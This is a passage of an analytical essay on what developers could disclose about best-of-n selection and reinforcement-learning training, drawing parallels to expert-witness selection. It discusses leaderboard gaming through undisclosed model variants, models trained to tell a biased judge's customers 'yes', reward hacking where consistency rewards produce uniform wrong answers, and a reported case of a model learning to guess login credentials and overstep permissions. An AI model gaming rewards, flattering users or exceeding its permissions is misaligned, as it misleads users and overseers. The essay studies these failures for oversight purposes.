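A biased judge causes this kind of failure. Suppose the supplement company has 20 yeses and 80 noes, and its judge ranks every yes above every no. A random group of ten contains at least one yes 89 percent of the time, so Majority-of-the-Bests returns yes, while a plain majority vote would return no. Voting among the winners corrects for noise in the scores, but not for the judge's consistent preference for the wrong answer.

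Automatic methods also give the evaluator a single answer. She should probably know if that answer won with only 51 percent of the votes, so an operator who uses such a method still has a reason to publish the vote split.

### Keeping an honest record

To disclose how many experts they consulted, lawyers would have to decide which telephone calls count as consultations. Best-of-n software can log every sample, its score and the settings that produced it, so an exact count takes almost no extra work, though the evaluator still has to trust whoever keeps the log.

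An operator could run the procedure several times and disclose only one run. In the supplier dispute, best-of-8 has a 15 percent chance of finding an answer that omits the email. Running it ten times raises the chance to 80 percent, because the real n is then 80. The log of the chosen run would accurately record eight samples, but it would make the omission look more typical than it is, since at least one in eight of the disclosed answers would omit the email, compared with one in fifty overall.

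Changing the prompt is even easier. An operator can reword the question until the model nearly always says yes, then draw a single sample. An accurate log would show n = 1 and no rejected answers. Robertson raised a similar objection about experts, that counting them does not catch a lawyer who picks a sympathetic one on the first try. So the operator also needs to disclose the prompt, and preferably the earlier versions that gave less favorable results.

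Gelbach answers the worry about enforcement in litigation by pointing out that much of pretrial disclosure already relies on the honour system. Lawyers appear in court repeatedly, so severe penalties for the few who get caught might keep most of them honest. A company that sells answers every day also has a reputation to protect, but it may not face penalties like those a court can impose.

Robertson's intermediary would avoid some of this difficulty because it would report the count itself. For best-of-n, the company that hosts the model could be the intermediary when the operator is a separate business. Its records would include repeated runs and discarded prompts, unless the operator had spread them over several accounts or hosts.

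Farina and colleagues note that proving a sender selected the evidence requires either an audit of how the sender chose it or a statistical pattern across many disclosures. An evaluator with access to the same model can check more directly, because best-of-n doesn't change the weights. She can ask the question in her own words, draw 20 new answers and see how often they agree with the one she received.

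### A leaderboard with undisclosed variants

The dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, illustrates these arguments. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best version's score, which is best-of-n applied to models instead of answers. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

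In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the published score by about 50 points. They also entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two. Anyone who could publish only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that the two scores for the identical models are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but someone who picks the higher score is exploiting exactly this random variation.

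The two sides also propose different remedies. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena prefers to retest the winner. Votes cast after the release played no part in choosing it, so the effect of luck on its score shrinks as they accumulate.

Retesting the winner deals with the winner's curse without disclosing any of the losers. For best-of-n, an independent judge could score the chosen answer again. But this only corrects the score. A company that picks the version Arena's voters like best keeps that advantage however many new votes come in. LMArena considers picking this way a good method of finding the best model, and it is if voters prefer the models that are actually better. In the supplement company's case, even if the second score for the chosen yes were accurate, the evaluator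 still wouldn't know about the 80 noes.

The leaderboard has since adopted the retesting approach. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If they release one, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many versions a company tried.

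Readers therefore have to rely on parties with a stake in the matter. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

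## What can be disclosed about a model trained by reinforcement learning

Suppose the supplement company stops using its selector and trains the model with the same judge instead. The model now answers yes to nearly every customer, and the software samples only one answer each time. If a rule requires the company to disclose how many answers it sampled and the text of the ones it rejected, the company can truthfully reply that n was 1 and that it rejected nothing.

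In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the selection happened during training, when the judge scored a great many answers, most of them to other questions. Its effects are in the weights. Drawing 20 fresh answers works well as a check against best-of-n, but here the evaluator will get about 20 yeses. The nearest legal parallel is the lawyer who handpicks a sympathetic expert on the first try, a case Robertson thought a count of the experts consulted would miss. To learn what the judge did, the evaluator needs information about the training or about the model before training.

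### Counting the training samples

The most literal substitute for n is the number of answers the judge scored. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems at every training step, or 256,000 answers in 500 steps. It used this procedure with two judges, one that checked answers against the true ones and one that rewarded agreement among the samples. On the largest set of problems, the model trained on true answers kept improving, while the model trained on agreement began to get worse after 400 to 600 steps. An evaluator could not have used the sample count to tell the two models apart.

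The count of scored answers can also be zero for the question she cares about. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on eight graph puzzles, repeated many times. Its score on a set of ordinary mathematics problems rose by 21 points, although the judge had not scored any answers to those problems.

Disclosing how the judge assigned its scores is more informative, but only if the disclosure is detailed. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model under two scoring rules. When a program's score was the fraction of tests it passed, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent. When a program earned credit only for passing every test, the share fell to 9.2 percent. A developer could accurately describe both runs as "scored by running tests".

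Access to the judge itself would be better, because an auditor could give the supplement company's judge two answers about the same weak study, one yes and one no, and see which scores higher.

### Twenty nats and 1.3 billion draws

KL divergence from the initial policy seems to put all this selection into one number. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. When n is large the second term is close to 1, so solving for n gives

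equivalent n ≈ e^(KL + 1).

If training has moved a model by 20 nats, its equivalent n is therefore e²¹, or about 1.3 billion. A customer told that her answer was comparable to the best of 1.3 billion would probably distrust it, but she can tell very little from that number about whether the answer is trustworthy.

Two hypothetical models are trained from the initial model that says yes in 20 percent of draws. The "polite" model has learned only to open every answer with a particular polite paragraph, which the initial model would have written word for word once in 485 million draws. The "agreeable" model has learned only to say yes every time.

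| | Polite model | Agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the initial policy | 20 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Equivalent n | 1.3 billion | about 13 |
| Share of yes answers | 20% | 100% |
| Credence on a neutral question | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The harmless change of style has a much larger equivalent n. Averaging over all questions can also hide the agreeable model's change. If only one question in 1,000 concerns the company's products, the 1.6 nats add 0.0016 nats to the average.

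A reported KL can also mislead if readers mistake its units. Shafayat and colleagues report KL as an average per token, as is common, but the formula uses the total over the whole answer. Twenty nats spread over a 500-token answer is 0.04 nats per token, and putting 0.04 into the formula would give an equivalent n between 1 and 2.

The inversion can also give too low an n, because the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n. In the two-answer model that Beirami and colleagues used as a counterexample, best-of-10 and best-of-1,000 have almost the same divergence, and the inversion gives an n of about 4 for both.

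Estimates of KL can also miss visible changes. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that their estimates did not reflect. They point out that policies with the same KL can behave very differently, and that a developer who optimizes against an estimate may end up exploiting its errors.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so even a perfect measurement of KL would not make training and selection comparable. Training that uses twenty nats may raise the judge's score no more than selection that uses a few.

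KL is more useful for detecting problems within a single run. When Shafayat and colleagues' model began to fail, its KL divergence from the initial model rose sharply. An auditor could use a record of KL over time to decide which part of a run to examine, but she would still have to read the model's answers to find out what had gone wrong.

### Going back to the initial policy

An evaluator could instead ask how likely the initial policy was to give the same answer. Best-of-n cannot raise an answer's probability by more than a factor of n, so to match the effect of training, n would have to be at least the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The agreeable model's probability of saying yes rose from 0.2 to 1, so the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5.

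This works for a conclusion but not for an exact text. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the typical probability of each token. On some competition problems, it was 1.70 under the initial model and 2.12 under ProRL, the version with long reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the same text roughly 10^96 times less likely under ProRL. A developer would do better to draw, say, 1,000 answers from the initial model and count how many reach the same conclusion.

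The developer could also show some of the initial model's answers beside the trained model's, which is probably the closest substitute for showing rejected samples. A customer who sees that the initial model's answer was no 80 times in 100, while the trained model's is always yes, knows that training changed the answer.

The evaluator does not know whether training improved the model. At its best, Shafayat and colleagues' model was about twice as accurate on new problems as its initial version, so an evaluator who preferred the initial version's answers would have chosen less accurate ones. As with rejected samples, she also needs to know each version's accuracy on similar questions.

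Someone must also decide which model counts as the initial one, because developers train in several stages. The earliest version only continues text. Rahman and colleagues had to start from instruction-trained Llama models because the base versions did not reliably follow the required format. A later version gives more usable answers but may already contain the bias, as Sharma and colleagues found with sycophancy. If the company makes the choice, it could pick the version that makes the change look smallest. It may also have good reasons not to release an early version that lacks safeguards, but it could run that version on an auditor's questions.

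### Comparing reports with beliefs

Researchers can test directly whether a trained model's claims match its beliefs, and the test doesn't depend on n. The agreeable model would fail because it says yes with a credence of 0.2. But a model whose beliefs had drifted along with its claims would pass, so the developer would also have to report the initial model's credence.

A published measure can also become a training target. If the company trained the model to score well on the Bullshit Index, the model might learn to answer the neutral question with the same yes it gives to customers, which would improve its score without improving any customer's answer.

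### How disclosure could remove disagreement

Disclosing rejected samples could backfire in a similar way. Suppose customers see what share of a model's samples agree with the answer they received, and give higher ratings when that share is high. If the developer trains the model on those ratings, training will reward agreement between samples. Agreement can increase because the model becomes more accurate or because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't use the ratings to update the model's weights.

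The studies described here did not test this argument by showing rejected samples to a judge. But several groups have trained models to agree with themselves, usually because they had no answer key, and their results are a fairly close test of the mechanism.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time, and each answer earns the probability that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is

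0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The wrong answer earns 0.60 and the right one 0.40, so training makes the wrong answer more common. That widens the gap between their rewards, and the next update favors the wrong answer even more. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a simplified model of a single question that the answer that starts in the lead almost always wins, whether or not it is true, unless something keeps the answers spread out. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result for a judge that rewards only the majority answer, and it also holds whether or not the leading answer is true.

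Shafayat and colleagues trained a model with a judge that gave 1 to answers matching the most common of the 32 samples and 0 to the rest. Rewarding agreement helped at first. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the true answers. On the largest set, agreement eventually jumped while accuracy collapsed, because the model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. This earned full reward because the judge never checked the answer against the problem.

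*From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement and accuracy on competition problems. Agreement rose much faster when a majority vote supplied the answers than when the judge had the true ones, and accuracy did not rise as fast as agreement.

According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority votes can keep their reasoning largely orderly and then insert a wrong but consistent answer at the end. Rahman and colleagues describe a model that answered 0 to unrelated questions and earned full reward, although its reasoning had reached the right answers. A customer who saw only the final answers would find unanimous support for 0, but would have a good chance of noticing the problem if they also read the reasoning.

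All these judges rewarded agreement and nothing else. Customers' ratings would also reflect other qualities, so the pressure would be weaker.

Developers can reward disagreement among a model's answers. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers when they trained a small model on mathematics problems. The bonus prevented the collapse and kept more right answers among the samples, but single answers were less accurate than without it. Its effect depends on its size and on when the developer adds it. With groups of 32 samples, their theory requires a coefficient of about 0.29, or two to three times that if the bonus is added after GRPO has divided the scores by their standard deviation.

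The remaining disagreement may then reflect the developer's settings more than the model's uncertainty. In another version of Hwang and Hwang's model, training pulls the probabilities towards an even split among ten possible answers. If one answer starts with more than half the probability and the others share the rest equally, it ends with 95 percent when the pull is 0.05 and 76 percent when it is 0.2. These results are the same whether the answer started at 60 percent or 90 percent, so an evaluator would be mistaken to read the other 24 percent in the second case as doubt.

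A simpler precaution is to keep the disclosed samples, and customers' reactions to them, out of training.

### A narrower range of answers

Training can narrow a model's answers even when nobody rewards agreement, as happened in the experiments on mathematics and with Bagirov and colleagues' coding model. Training with their better scoring rule raised the coding model's first-attempt success but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts, from 54.1 to 51.6 percent on one set of programming problems and from 51.0 to 49.3 percent on another. The entropy of its answers also shifted towards zero. Best-of-n with a perfect judge would therefore work slightly worse on the trained model at large n.

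The size of the effect depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of one model, trained on the same problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 41 percent of a mathematics test on the first attempt, compared with 36 percent for the version trained to imitate worked solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the reinforcement learning version solved 55 percent and the imitation-trained version solved 67 percent.

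Training can remove objections in the same way that it can remove right answers. If the initial policy raised a useful objection in 1 percent of draws and training has almost eliminated it, neither the evaluator nor a better selector will find it among the new samples.

Bagirov and colleagues propose training for the best answer in a group rather than the average one. Their method raised the best score among several attempts by up to 3.7 points over the alternatives they tested. It should help preserve useful variety, but if the judge favours the supplement company, its scores would still determine which answer counts as best.

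### Blind experts and blind judges

Robertson's scheme tries to prevent the damage, whereas disclosure comes after it. He was concerned that lawyers shape experts' opinions as well as choose among experts, and shaping is the closer parallel to training. His blinded experts don't know which side hired them, so they cannot lean towards it. Gelbach sees blinding as a way to make his own assumption that experts are sincere hold in practice.

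Robertson has reason to think technical training is not enough protection against bias. He cites research in which the same fingerprint examiner gave inconsistent opinions on the same task after receiving different background information. He also expects litigants to choose blinding voluntarily, because in laboratory experiments blinded experts were more credible and the side that used them got better outcomes.

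The obvious counterpart in training is a judge whose approval doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. The developer could remove the supplement company's name and wishes from the prompt, so that the judge sees only the study, a neutral question and the answer. To test this, an auditor could attach the same answer to two versions of the original request, one from the company and one from a critic who hopes the product fails. If the scores differ, the judge is rewarding the model for pleasing whoever asked. Liang and colleagues' delayed ratings had a related purpose, since a customer who knows how a purchase turned out has less reason to reward false hope.

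A blind expert doesn't know who is paying, but nobody can hide the judge's score from a model in training, because the score changes the model's weights. If a blind judge gives confident answers higher scores, the model will learn to give such answers to the company and the critic alike. Robertson's intermediary could also pick experts at random, so that different cases get different experts and no one person's quirks have much influence. By contrast, a single reward model may score every answer in a training run.

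The blinding can also fail, since an answer that begins "Good news for your product" can reveal to the judge who asked. The model still reads the user's wishes, and may keep a habit of catering to them from earlier training. A judge also shouldn't always ignore those wishes. Someone asking about a frightening diagnosis may want a gentle explanation, so the judge would need to know the user's wishes when assessing the tone, after checking the facts without them.

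Robertson's rule that a litigant who uses one blinded opinion must disclose the others may be easier to apply to reinforcement learning than the blinding itself. A developer might train several models with blind judges and release the one it liked best. Under the rule, if it advertised the blind judging, it would also have to disclose the other training runs.

### What developers publish now

Developers already publish long reports, called system cards, with their main models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data in general terms and says that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Its training section gives no sample counts, KL divergence or comparison with an initial policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference in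 the training summary for the next version, released in November 2026.

The 5.1 card is more informative about scoring mistakes. Some tasks used to train the model to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later runs. An evaluator learns more from this account than from a KL figure, because it identifies what the judge rewarded and where else the behaviour appeared. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. A similar account of what the old grading rewarded would be useful.

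Current practice also includes measuring honesty. The 5.1 card covers MASK, a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. An earlier card from Anthropic, published in April 2026, has sections on monitoring the model's internal activations during reinforcement learning and on how post-training affected its tendency to overstep its permissions. Developers can evidently make such comparisons, and could extend them to claims that their judges might favour.

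Outside assessors may test a different version of a model from the one customers use. According to thezvi, the evaluation group METR assessed the capabilities of an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the released version. These differences matter even more for drift, because a few more rounds of training can change how a model reports its beliefs.

System cards are also selective. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the 5.1 card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate, and its only reservations were about omissions, including details of two further observations by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe these observations and considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported. Readers without access to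 the internal record cannot check this.
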